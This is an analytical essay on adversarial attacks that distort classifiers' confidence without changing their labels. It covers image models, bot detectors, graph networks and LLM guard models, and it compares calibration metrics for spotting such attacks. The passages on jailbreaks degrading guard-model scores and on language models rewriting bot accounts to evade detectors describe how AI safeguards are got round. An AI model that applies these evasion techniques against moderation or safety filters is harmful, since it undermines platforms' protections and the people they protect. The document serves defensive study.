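Suppose the classifier gives the original picture $x$ the label $k$, and let $p_j(\tilde x)$ be the probability it assigns to class $j$ for the altered picture $\tilde x$. The *underconfidence attack* shrinks the predicted label's lead over the runner-up, and the *overconfidence attack* shrinks its distance from certainty:

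$$
\text{underconfidence:}\quad \min_{\tilde x}\;\Bigl[p_k(\tilde x)-\max_{j\ne k}p_j(\tilde x)\Bigr]
\qquad\quad
\text{overconfidence:}\quad \min_{\tilde x}\;\bigl[1-p_k(\tilde x)\bigr]
$$

Both attacks limit how much the picture can change and require the predicted label to stay the same, $\hat y(\tilde x)=\hat y(x)$. They discard any alteration that would flip the label, however much it would move the confidence. In a two-class detector, a predicted class with probability $p_k$ leads the other by $2p_k-1$, and an underconfidence attack shrinks this lead by pushing confidence towards 0.5.

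The *maximum miscalibration attack* combines the two. It uses the true label to make the classifier underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong, as ACE does. The *random confidence attack* picks a random target for each picture, between the lowest possible confidence and 1, and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less extreme than those from the other attacks, but they are largely meaningless.

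### The largest possible calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues proved that the maximum miscalibration attack cannot raise a classifier's expected calibration error above $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the classifier's accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes.

A short proof starts from the definition of ECE. Let $c_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_i$ be its confidence. The gap in each bin is the absolute value of the average of $c_i-\hat p_i$, which can't be larger than the average of the absolute values. Adding up the bins gives

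$$
\mathrm{ECE}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|c_i-\hat p_i|
$$

The predicted label has the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, so its confidence is at least $1/K$. A correct prediction therefore contributes at most $1-1/K$ to the sum. A wrong prediction contributes at most 1. Since a share $q$ of the predictions are correct,

$$
\mathrm{ECE}\le q\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK
$$

The attack reaches this limit if it puts all the correct predictions at $1/K$ and all the wrong ones at 1, because the two groups then fall into different bins and their errors can't cancel out. (In practice the correct predictions have to stay very slightly above $1/K$ to keep their labels.)

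For a two-class detector with an accuracy of 0.88, the limit is 1 − 0.88/2, or 0.56. At that limit, the 880 bots among the 1,000 flagged accounts would score just above 0.50, and the 120 innocent accounts would score 1.00. The detector would still label all 1,000 as bots, and 88% of the flags would still be right. But the platform would suspend only the 120 innocent accounts and send all 880 bots to moderators.

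The limit on calibration error depends heavily on the number of classes. With 100 classes and the same accuracy, the limit is 0.99, because confidence can fall to 0.01 instead of the 0.50 possible with two. Calibration errors from experiments with many classes therefore don't apply directly to a detector that only separates bots from humans.

### What happened to the classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 500 test pictures and averaged the results over three trained versions. In the black-box attacks below, the attacker submitted altered pictures and saw the network's probabilities for each one. Each submission counts as one query.

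| Attack on ResNet-50 | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.916 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.881 | 0.540 | 0.465 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.881 | 0.124 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.881 | 0.606 | 0.502 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.881 | 0.558 | 0.514 | 43 |

The constraint guarantees that accuracy stays at 0.881, so the finding is how far confidence could move. The network's confidence was within about 5 percentage points of its accuracy before the attacks and about 61 points away afterward, with a median of roughly 42 queries per picture. The calibration error stayed well below its limit of 0.99 partly because each attack stopped after 1,000 attempts.

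The same attack raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.419 on German traffic signs and from 0.035 to 0.397 on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, was no more resistant, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.064 to 0.616.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested the ordinary evasion attack on which they had based theirs. It greatly reduced accuracy but consistently caused less miscalibration than their version, which kept the labels unchanged. This supports treating attacks on confidence as a separate threat. Standard tools for detecting manipulated images were also less effective against the new attacks, and none of the defences in the study fully solved the problem.

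The white-box attacks were usually weaker than the black-box ones, even though the attacker knew more. On ResNet-50, the white-box version of the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE only to 0.187. Obadinma and colleagues think this is because the steps that move confidence the most also tend to flip the label, so the attack has to leave them out. The lower figure probably reflects Obadinma and colleagues' particular method and doesn't mean that knowing the model is useless, since Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box attack was much stronger than their black-box one.

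### Why underconfidence does more damage for less effort

Attackers may have different reasons for raising and lowering confidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence, which hides a system's mistakes, from underconfidence, which makes all its predictions look unreliable, so users may start to disregard them. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) add that if a company monitors calibration, an attacker could spoil it so that the company notices and takes the model out of service.

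The overconfidence attack barely raised the ECE in most of Obadinma and colleagues' tests because their classifiers were already accurate. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, the ECE equals the share of predictions that are wrong, $1-q$. For the network in the table that is about 0.12, which the attack reached and could not have exceeded.

On Caltech-101, the overconfidence attack even improved the ECE slightly, from 0.035 to 0.028. ResNet-50 was right 97% of the time but had an average confidence of 94%, so raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy.

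Raising confidence can worsen calibration more when a model is less accurate. Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 on ImageNet and measured a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of images. Raising the model's confidence in all its predictions increased this ECE from 3.7% to 23.7%. The formula gives almost the same result if their model was as accurate as Galil and El-Yaniv's ResNet50, which was wrong 24% of the time.

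An underconfidence attack can cause a much larger calibration error in an accurate classifier than an overconfidence attack can. If it pushes every confidence down to $1/K$, the ECE is $q-1/K$, or 0.87 for the network in the table. For a two-class detector with an accuracy of 0.88, the ECE is 0.38, still about three times the 0.12 that overconfidence could cause.

Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues chose test images with confidence close to 0.90 and tried to move it about ten points in each direction. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 needed a median of about 6 queries for the decrease and 31 for the increase. Starting from 0.80, it needed about 4 for the decrease and 7 for the increase. The vision transformer needed about 9 queries to lower confidence from 0.90 and nearly 900 to raise it.

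The way classifiers compute probabilities explains at least part of this difference. In a typical two-class network, the raw value behind a probability $p$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It has to change more and more for each extra point of confidence as $p$ gets close to 1:

| Change in confidence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | +2.40 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | −0.54 |
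| 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.81 |

Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 takes about three times as large a change as lowering it to 0.80. Starting from 0.80, the ratio is only 1.5, which fits the smaller difference in queries.

For account detectors, this arithmetic favours people who run bots. If a platform automatically suspends accounts that score 0.95 or higher, a bot at 0.95 can escape by lowering its score to 0.94, a change in log-odds of just 0.19. Getting an innocent account suspended by raising its score from 0.60 to 0.95 takes a change of 2.54, about 13 times as large. The effort also depends on which features the attacker can alter, so the second attack isn't necessarily 13 times as hard.

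### Does the attacker need to know the right answers?

ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack treat correct and incorrect predictions differently, so the attacker has to know which are which. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness of their method, ACE, for large-scale attacks. They suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or could ignore the true labels and raise confidence in one class while lowering it in the other.

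People who run bots don't have this problem with their own accounts, because they know that every one is a bot. They also don't need to know how the detector labelled an account, because the strongest attack lowers the bot's score either way. The attack reduces the detector's confidence if it correctly labelled the bot as violating, and increases its confidence if it wrongly labelled the bot as harmless.

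What operators lack is control over innocent accounts, whose scores the full attack would raise. In the example, that would hardly matter. Suppose all 880 flagged bots drop to just above 0.50, while the innocent accounts stay where they were, with 80 at 0.60 and 40 at 0.95. The calibration error is then

$$
\mathrm{ECE}\approx 0.88\times0.50+0.08\times0.60+0.04\times0.95\approx0.53
$$

which is close to the limit of 0.56. The only accounts left above the action threshold would be innocent, so every automatic suspension would be a mistake. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that every bot manages to lower its score. An operator who controls only some of the bots would do less damage.

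Attacks that don't use the true labels can also badly damage calibration. In Obadinma and colleagues' main experiment, the underconfidence and random confidence attacks reached ECEs of 0.540 and 0.558 without the labels, compared with 0.606 for the attack that used them. The labels made a bigger difference in Emde and colleagues' results. With pixel changes of at most 2/255, lowering the probability of the true label raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, while lowering the probability of the model's predicted label raised it to 25.2%.

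True labels are most valuable to an attacker who wants to reverse the confidence ranking, so that wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this on four models that answer written questions about pictures. They altered each picture but required the model's answer to stay the same, character for character. They then measured the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

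The study measured the models' confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Before the attack, the median AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attacker who knew which answers were correct lowered it to 0.09 or less in every case, almost completely reversing the ranking. An attacker who didn't know could use the model's original confidence to guess which answers were correct, then lower high confidence and raise low confidence. This reduced the AUC to between 0.26 and 0.46, still below the 0.5 expected by chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this version on only two of the seven measures.

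They also simulated a system that accepts answers above a confidence threshold, much as a platform acts on scores above a threshold. They set the threshold so the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. After an attack, it accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack directly at the system, the answers it accepted were less accurate than the model's answers as a whole, for all four models and all three sets of questions.

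### Attacking a model from the outside

Most of these attackers could either see inside the model or query it repeatedly and read its probabilities. A bot operator usually can't do either, and might instead prepare an attack on a substitute detector and hope it works on the real one. Obadinma and colleagues tested this approach by preparing underconfidence attacks on a vision transformer and using the altered pictures on ResNet-50. The ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with pictures from the black-box method and to 0.196 with those from the white-box method. Both are far below the 0.540 from a direct attack.

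They also tested a combined classifier that averaged the outputs of the two networks. Its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.091 with the black-box pictures and to only 0.048 with the white-box ones. The white-box pictures also lowered its accuracy, which ECE alone doesn't show. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence fell to 0.637 with these pictures, so accuracy can't have been much above 0.69, and it must have been at least 0.89 before the attack. By the same reasoning, accuracy with the black-box pictures was at most about 0.80.

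An attack that preserves one model's labels can therefore change another's. A bot operator without access to the real detector can't guarantee that only the confidence will change, which weakens the case for expecting label-preserving attacks in practice. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack avoided this problem by checking the target's label for every altered picture, which a bot operator usually can't do.

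Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that their alterations didn't work on other models. They had to prepare a separate one for each picture, with full access to the model they were attacking.

Larger models were not clearly more resistant to attack. Obadinma and colleagues ran the maximum miscalibration attack on versions of ResNet with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and the ECE reached 0.531, 0.606 and 0.539, respectively. The median number of queries rose slightly with size, from 36 to 42 to 47. Networks trained with many more pictures of some classes than of others were more vulnerable than those trained on balanced sets.

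These experiments differ from account detection mainly in what the attacker can change. An attacker can shift every pixel of a picture slightly without altering what the picture shows. An account has features such as its age, posting times and friends. The operator can't change some of these, and changing others affects how useful the bot is. Making forty changes to a live account could also take weeks, while forty queries to an image classifier take moments.

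Text is closer to what moderators deal with, but there the evidence separates confidence from accuracy less clearly. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence that language models state in words, as in "the answer is B, 80%". Swapping in synonyms, adding typos or inserting distracting phrases cut average stated confidence by up to 30%. The attacks were also allowed to change the answers, and often did. In some tests they changed every answer that had originally been correct.

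*The Confidence Trap* (2026) brings label-preserving attacks to graph neural networks, which, like many bot detectors, classify each item partly by its connections.

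## Whether manipulating real detectors harms calibration more than accuracy

Many people who defend real systems doubt that anybody would attack a detector's calibration while leaving its accuracy intact. If they are right, damage to calibration alone occurs mostly in laboratory experiments, and a platform that tracks its detector's accuracy will notice any attack worth worrying about.

### The sceptical case

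Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a well-known version of this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. White-box attacks usually rely on gradients, which show which small change to an input would move a model's output the most. The group, which includes researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, argues that real attackers guess instead. Simple tricks work often enough that attackers have little reason to learn anything harder.

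Attackers also can't see much of what a detector does. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people it judges cannot readily observe its output. A spammer on Facebook may not find out whether, when or why the platform reacted to a post, and a reaction may reflect several detectors at once. An attack that needs forty readings of the score for every input can't get them. Facebook also filters spam in layers. In a conference talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) explained that the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries.

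The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied disguises with no recognizable signature, not optimizing a disguise. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when so many attacks of more common types already get through.

The talk reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, found no real incident involving gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detectors. It adds that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. Account features are linked in the same way, since a bot that posts more often also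 shortens the gaps between its posts.

A sceptic can go further and argue that worse calibration is a by-product of worse accuracy, so nobody needs to watch for it separately. People who run bots want the detector to label their accounts harmless, so they have no reason to stop just short of that. Once the detector starts mislabelling bots, its accuracy falls. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on detectors of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The realistic attacks reduced the performance of some detectors by 3–10% and did not harm others.

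### Reasons to move a score without flipping the label

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about evaders. A bot operator never sees the detector's label, only whether the account survives, which in the example pipeline depends on the action threshold of 0.95. A bot that scores 0.99 escapes automatic suspension if its score drops to 0.94, which takes a change in log-odds of about 1.8. Getting the detector to label it harmless takes a change of 4.6. An operator who stops making changes when the suspensions stop will leave many bots with scores between 0.50 and 0.95, still correctly labelled but with far too little confidence.

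How much the operator gains depends on what the platform does with such accounts. Under the advertising rule that Reuters reported at Meta, a scammer who scored just below 95% avoided a ban but paid higher rates. If the platform sends such accounts to human review, the operator may gain only a delay. *The Confidence Trap* gives the example of a fraudster who lowers their fraud score from 99% to 60% by connecting to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the account as fraudulent, but the score is too low for automatic action, so a person has to review the case.

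An attacker can waste moderators' time by pushing enough accounts into the score range for human review to overwhelm them, whether or not any particular account gets through. An attacker who wants an innocent rival suspended has to raise the score of an account that the detector already flags. Detectors that use connections between accounts may be vulnerable to this, because anyone can make bots follow a stranger.

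A classifier's score is most likely to change without the label changing when an operator tries to make a bot look harmless and only partly succeeds. The operator doesn't have to plan this outcome.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave about 9,000 phishing pages scores close to its decision boundary, and experts had to sort these pages by hand, about 290 a day. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.

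*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. It treats them as evidence that real attackers manipulate such systems, using their knowledge of the field instead of gradients. "Evaded" is a strong word for pages that went to human experts, but many attacks did end up in what amounts to a review band. We can't tell from this whether the scores were miscalibrated, because that depends on how many harmless pages got similar scores. A score near 0.5 is accurate if about half of the pages that receive it are harmless. We also don't know how many of the pages' owners were trying to fool a detector.

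Guesswork can also be quite efficient. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied entirely on their own expertise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best result and repeats, without computing a gradient.

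Bot operators can do much the same with accounts by creating hundreds, seeing which ones survive and copying those. They never learn a score, but the accounts they copy are mostly those that scored below the action threshold. Delayed and mixed signals slow this down, though some of the noise averages out over many accounts.

### Twitter bots that a language model disguised

Some tests of bot detectors focus on labels, meaning how well the detector tells bots from humans. *Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) tested this by setting a text-writing bot against a text-based detector and using the detector's output as the bot's reward, so that each could learn from the other. Despite the paper's title, the detector was not the Botometer tool.

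Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) also measured calibration in *What Does the Bot Say?* They trained ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to detect bots, using 1,000 labelled Twitter accounts. Five versions of the detector used different parts of an account's profile, posts and connections, and a majority vote decided the final label. The researchers tested the detectors on 1,183 accounts from TwiBot-20.

A language model then disguised the bots among these accounts. It rewrote their posts in several rounds, using scores from the attacker's own classifier as feedback, and chose accounts for them to follow or unfollow. The method needed no access to the detectors under test, which partly answers the objection that platforms hide their scores. The bots' scores on the attacker's classifier fell steadily from round to round, so an operator who stopped early would have a bot that was only partly disguised. GPT-4 judged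 that the new posts generally kept the content of the old ones, which matters because the bots must still spread their owner's message.

The table shows accuracy after edits to both posts and follow lists. Two different models did the editing, ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA2-70B.

| Detector | Accuracy, original bots | Bots edited by ChatGPT | Bots edited by LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN, an earlier graph network | 0.737 | 0.641 | 0.571 |
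| ChatGPT, profile and posts | 0.862 | 0.860 | 0.835 |
| ChatGPT, connections in random order | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.854 |
| ChatGPT, connections ordered by similarity | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.808 |
| ChatGPT, majority vote | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.850 |

As the sceptics would expect, BotRGCN's accuracy fell by 10 points in one case and 17 in the other, which any platform with freshly labelled accounts would notice. Feng and colleagues give no calibration error for BotRGCN, so we can't tell from the study whether its calibration suffered more than its accuracy.

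The majority vote was much more robust. ChatGPT's edits caused about 6 extra errors among the 1,183 accounts, and LLaMA2's caused about 58. The study suggests that a language model may recognize traces of its own writing. Operators can choose a different model from the platform's, so the larger number is probably the better guide. Both editing models are now several generations old.

The calibration test compared the original accounts with accounts that had both kinds of edit, as in the table. The ChatGPT detectors had an ECE of around 0.2 on the original accounts, and the edits raised it by an average of 28.4%, to about 0.26. The calculation used the probability that each detector gave to the word "human" or "bot". A majority vote produces no such probability, so the ECE describes the individual detectors, not the combined one.

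Whether calibration suffered more than accuracy depends on which model did the editing, which the study doesn't specify for the calibration test. The ECE rose by about 5.7 percentage points. Across the three individual ChatGPT detectors in the table, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points with ChatGPT's edits and fell by 4.6 points with LLaMA2's. So calibration worsened but accuracy did not if the test used ChatGPT's edits, while both worsened by about the same amount if it used LLaMA2's.

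In the second case, the loss of accuracy and the rise in calibration error could even be the same damage. If a detector is overconfident and loses 4.6 points of accuracy while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error grows by 4.6 points. But these detectors must have been underconfident about some accounts. Since confidence never exceeds 1, overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the overall error rate, and the five detectors were wrong about 16% of the time on average before the edits, while their ECE was around 0.2. For the accounts they were underconfident about, a loss of accuracy would have brought accuracy closer to confidence, so the lost accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole increase in calibration error.

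Ordinary monitoring could also miss the majority vote's fall from 0.899 to 0.894, which would be hard to tell from chance. Even a larger fall shows up only if the platform knows the true labels. Platforms that take their labels from moderators' decisions can miss these errors because nobody reviews the accounts with low scores.

### Chatbot filters under jailbreak attacks

The widest reported gap between accuracy and calibration comes from chatbot filters, not account detectors. Liu and colleagues tested these filters, known as guard models, on 602 examples built from jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it. The jailbreaks targeted the chatbots, so any harm to the guard models' scores was a side effect. On these prompts, the guard model WildGuard had the best F1 in the study, 0.928, but an ECE of 0.349.

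The study found that guard models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence can't be the main problem here, however, if the F1 is correct. Let $T$ be the share of prompts that are harmful and that WildGuard flags, and let $E$ be the share that it labels wrongly in either direction. Then

$$
F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+E}
$$

Since $T$ and $E$ can't add up to more than 1, the error rate is highest when $T=1-E$, which gives

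$$
E\le\frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1}=\frac{0.144}{1.072}\approx 0.134
$$

WildGuard therefore mislabelled at most 13.4% of the prompts, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of the ECE. The other 0.215 or more must come from underconfidence. The study doesn't define its F1, and this calculation uses the usual version, which treats "harmful" as the class to find. Two other common versions, which give both classes equal weight or pool all the predictions, would limit the error rate to 7.2%, so overconfidence could account for even less of the ECE.

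This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. On another test set, most of WildGuard's predictions had confidence between 0.9 and 1. If its confidence on jailbreaks was equally high, the ECE could not reach 0.349. Softening the scores also lowered the ECE slightly, which again suggests overconfidence. A reliability diagram for the jailbreak prompts would show whether WildGuard was overconfident on them, but the published diagrams cover other test sets.

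If the F1 is right, WildGuard recognized most jailbreaks but scored them much too low, and a system that blocks only high-scoring prompts would let many through. If the ECE instead reflects overconfidence, WildGuard must have mislabelled at least 35% of the prompts. In that case the attack badly damaged its accuracy too, and the example doesn't support the claim that calibration fails first.

The results for the other guard models raise further doubts. The table compares the jailbreak prompts with a separate set of 239 undisguised harmful requests, so some of the change may come from differences between the requests rather than from the jailbreaks.

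| Guard model | ECE, undisguised harmful requests | ECE, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.303 | 0.596 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.088 | 0.462 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 |

WildGuard and Llama-Guard3 had the lowest ECE on undisguised requests, but their ECE was more than five times as high on jailbreaks. Both Aegis models were slightly better calibrated on jailbreaks. Llama-Guard was about equally badly calibrated on both sets, and its accuracy was also low. With two classes, ECE cannot exceed $1-q/2$ when a fraction $q$ of labels is right, so Llama-Guard's ECE of 0.693 means that at most 61% of its labels were right.

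All six models had a much lower ECE when they judged the chatbot's reply instead of the user's prompt. WildGuard's ECE on replies was 0.131. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the replies less than the prompts, so the replies look more like the models' training data. Facebook's detector looks at an account's friends for a similar reason.

A small experiment in the study shows that a single word can change a model's score substantially. Llama-Guard3 gave a blank prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe, but gave the prompt "unsafe" a probability of only 0.531. The label stayed the same, but the model had almost no confidence in it. The same word flipped the original Llama-Guard's label, lowering the probability from 0.755 to 0.182. The same manipulation can therefore damage only confidence in one model but accuracy in another.

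### Attacks on a graph network's connections

Bots can also change whom they follow, which affects detectors that use connections between accounts. *The Confidence Trap* tests this kind of manipulation on graph networks, with an attacker who can add or remove only the target's own links. A bot operator has roughly the same control, but would not know the network's gradients and confidence scores, which this attacker does. On most of the datasets, the networks sorted scientific papers by topic, and none of the tasks was bot detection.

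Keeping the label unchanged was difficult. A link is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. A single change often flipped the label, and a simple adaptation of Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack failed in 24 of 100 attempts. The researchers therefore designed a stronger attack that avoids links likely to flip the label, restores the label if it does flip, and explores several combinations of changes at once. An operator who can't see the label can't do this, and will sometimes flip it by accident. The fall in BotRGCN's accuracy is consistent with such accidental flips.

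The researchers had recalibrated the networks in the table with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number. The table omits accuracy because the attacks had to preserve the labels.

| Dataset | ECE, no attack | ECE, simple underconfidence attack | ECE, stronger underconfidence attack | ECE, overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
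| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.041 |

The study's main results table starts with the simple attack rather than the unattacked network, so readers can easily underestimate the total damage. On PubMed, the ECE under the stronger attack was 1.8 times its value under the simple attack and 2.5 times its value with no attack. The overconfidence attack did less harm on every dataset and slightly improved the ECE on CiteSeer. The recalibration method also mattered. With DCGC, which adjusts the weight of each link, the ECE on Cora was 0.028 under the stronger attack, below its unattacked value of 0.047.

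The study also gives a formula for the worst an overconfidence attack can do. With accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, it is

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{(K-2)\,q+1}{K}
$$

The usual answer is $1-q$, as for the image classifiers. The difference matters for bot detectors because the formula always gives 0.5 when there are two classes. A detector that was always right and always certain would therefore have a calibration error of 0.5 instead of zero.

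The mistake is in the proof, which uses a class-by-class version of ECE. For each class, this version compares the network's predicted probability with the share of cases that belong to the class, then averages over all classes. After a perfect overconfidence attack, every probability is either 0 or 1. When the network assigns a case a probability of 0 for some class, that should count as an error only if the case belongs to that class. The proof instead treats cases as errors when the network correctly assigned them to *other* classes.

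If we follow the definition, each wrong prediction counts twice, once for the class the network chose and once for the class it should have chosen. The result is

$$
\text{class-by-class ECE}=\frac{2(1-q)}{K}
$$

which for two classes equals the usual $1-q$. This reverses one of the study's conclusions, that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to overconfidence attacks. They are less vulnerable, as with the image classifiers. The experiments agree with the correction. The published formula gives at least 0.5 for any network that is right at least half the time, but no overconfidence attack in the study produced an ECE above 0.09. For underconfidence attacks, the study's formula is the familiar $q-1/K$, so more accurate networks really are more vulnerable to those.

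The class-by-class measure may also explain why the errors in the table are so small. In a comparison of attack methods, the stronger attack lowered confidence by an average of 0.364. With accuracy unchanged, that should push ordinary ECE well above 0.2, but the highest value in the study's main table is 0.16. If the experiments averaged over classes as the proof does, the same fall would raise the error on Cora, which has seven classes, to only about 2 × 0.364/7, or 0.10, and the reported value is 0.089. The comparison covered only 100 attempts, so this is not conclusive. If the explanation is right, the same fall in confidence would raise the ECE of a two-class bot detector several times as much.

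The same comparison included an attacker who computed no gradients and changed the target's links at random. This lowered confidence by 0.237 on average, about two-thirds as much as the stronger attack, and the study counts all 100 attempts as successes. An operator who rewired a thousand bots at random without seeing the labels would probably get some labelled harmless and leave others in the review band, so both accuracy and calibration would suffer.

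## Which measurements reveal the damage

A platform that suspects manipulation can check its detector's calibration with many different measures. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 and estimated that researchers add about ten more each year. Several of the most popular measures miss the kind of damage described so far.

We can check this easily with the example of 1,000 flagged accounts because we know what changed. The table shows ten measures for the original accounts and for three attacks. Two of the attacks appeared earlier. In one, 400 bots drop from 0.95 to 0.60, and in the other, 80 innocent accounts rise from 0.60 to 0.95. In the third, shown in the last column, 80 bots drop while 80 innocent accounts rise, so the two groups swap scores. The swap is a useful test, although it is harder to carry out because the attacker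 has to raise the scores of accounts they don't own.

| Measure | Original | 400 bots lowered | 80 innocent accounts raised | 80 of each swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cut at 0.50 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| F1, cut at 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, cut at 0.95 | 84% | 44% | 76% | 68% |
| Precision of suspensions | 95% | 90% | 86% | 85% |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.538 | 0.432 | 0.386 |
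| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Log loss | 0.293 | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.497 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov error | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mean score | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

### Accuracy, F1 and precision

Accuracy and F1 stay the same in every column because no account's predicted label changes. The simplest remedy is to compute them at the score threshold the platform uses for suspensions. With a threshold of 0.95, accuracy falls from 84% to 44% and F1 from 0.90 to 0.56 when the 400 bots lower their scores. A platform that already has labelled accounts needs no more data to do this.

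Accuracy at a threshold of 0.95 weights a missed bot and a wrongful suspension equally, and it doesn't reflect changes in scores that stay on the same side of the threshold. A platform with different thresholds for shops and week-old accounts also needs a separate accuracy figure for each.

Precision at the action threshold is the measurement that matters most to innocent users, but it is a poor indicator of evasion. In the example, it falls only from 95% to 90% when more than half of the bots above the threshold escape. With a better detector, the fall would be even smaller. If only 8 of the 800 suspended accounts were innocent, losing 400 bots would lower precision from 99% to 98%. The share of bots that the platform suspends shows the evasion much more clearly, dropping from 86% to 41%, but to calculate it the platform has to know how many bots it didn't suspend.

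### AUC

The AUC changes sharply under all three attacks. In two of them it falls below 0.5, so a randomly chosen innocent account is more likely than not to outscore a randomly chosen bot. But the table covers only flagged accounts. Suppose the platform also has 19,000 innocent accounts with scores near 0 and calculates the AUC for all 20,000. Almost every comparison then pairs a bot with an innocent account that it easily outscores, and the attack by the 400 bots lowers the AUC only from 0.999 to 0.997.

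The AUC depends only on ranking, so it would also stay at 0.765 if the scores of all 800 accounts at 0.95 fell to 0.80, even though the platform would then suspend nobody.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), attacks on a detector of AI-generated pictures lowered its AUC from 0.997 to 0.938, which still looks excellent, but the share of fake pictures it labelled real rose from 1% to 36%. Most of the fakes evidently still scored higher than most of the real pictures, but many now fell below the threshold. The detector's ECE was about 0.25 under one version of the attack. Unlike a label-preserving attack, this one would also have lowered the detector's accuracy.

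### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and truth, needs no bins. It also splits into two parts, which Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe as the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. If $f_g$ is the share of bots among the accounts with score $s_g$, and $w_g$ is the fraction of all accounts with that score, then

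$$
\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(f_g-s_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,f_g(1-f_g)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}
$$

The second part is small when the accounts that share a score are almost all bots or almost all innocent. For the original accounts, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.086. After the 400 bots lower their scores, the first part rises to 0.044 and the second to 0.105. About 70% of the total increase therefore comes from miscalibrated probabilities, and the rest comes from scores that separate bots from innocent accounts less well.

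That loss is nearly total. If the detector gave all 1,000 accounts the same score, 0.88, the calibration error would be 0 and the remaining uncertainty would be 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.106. After the attack, the two scores give almost no more information about an account than that single score would. The distinction matters for repairs because calibration alone can't fix ranking errors, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

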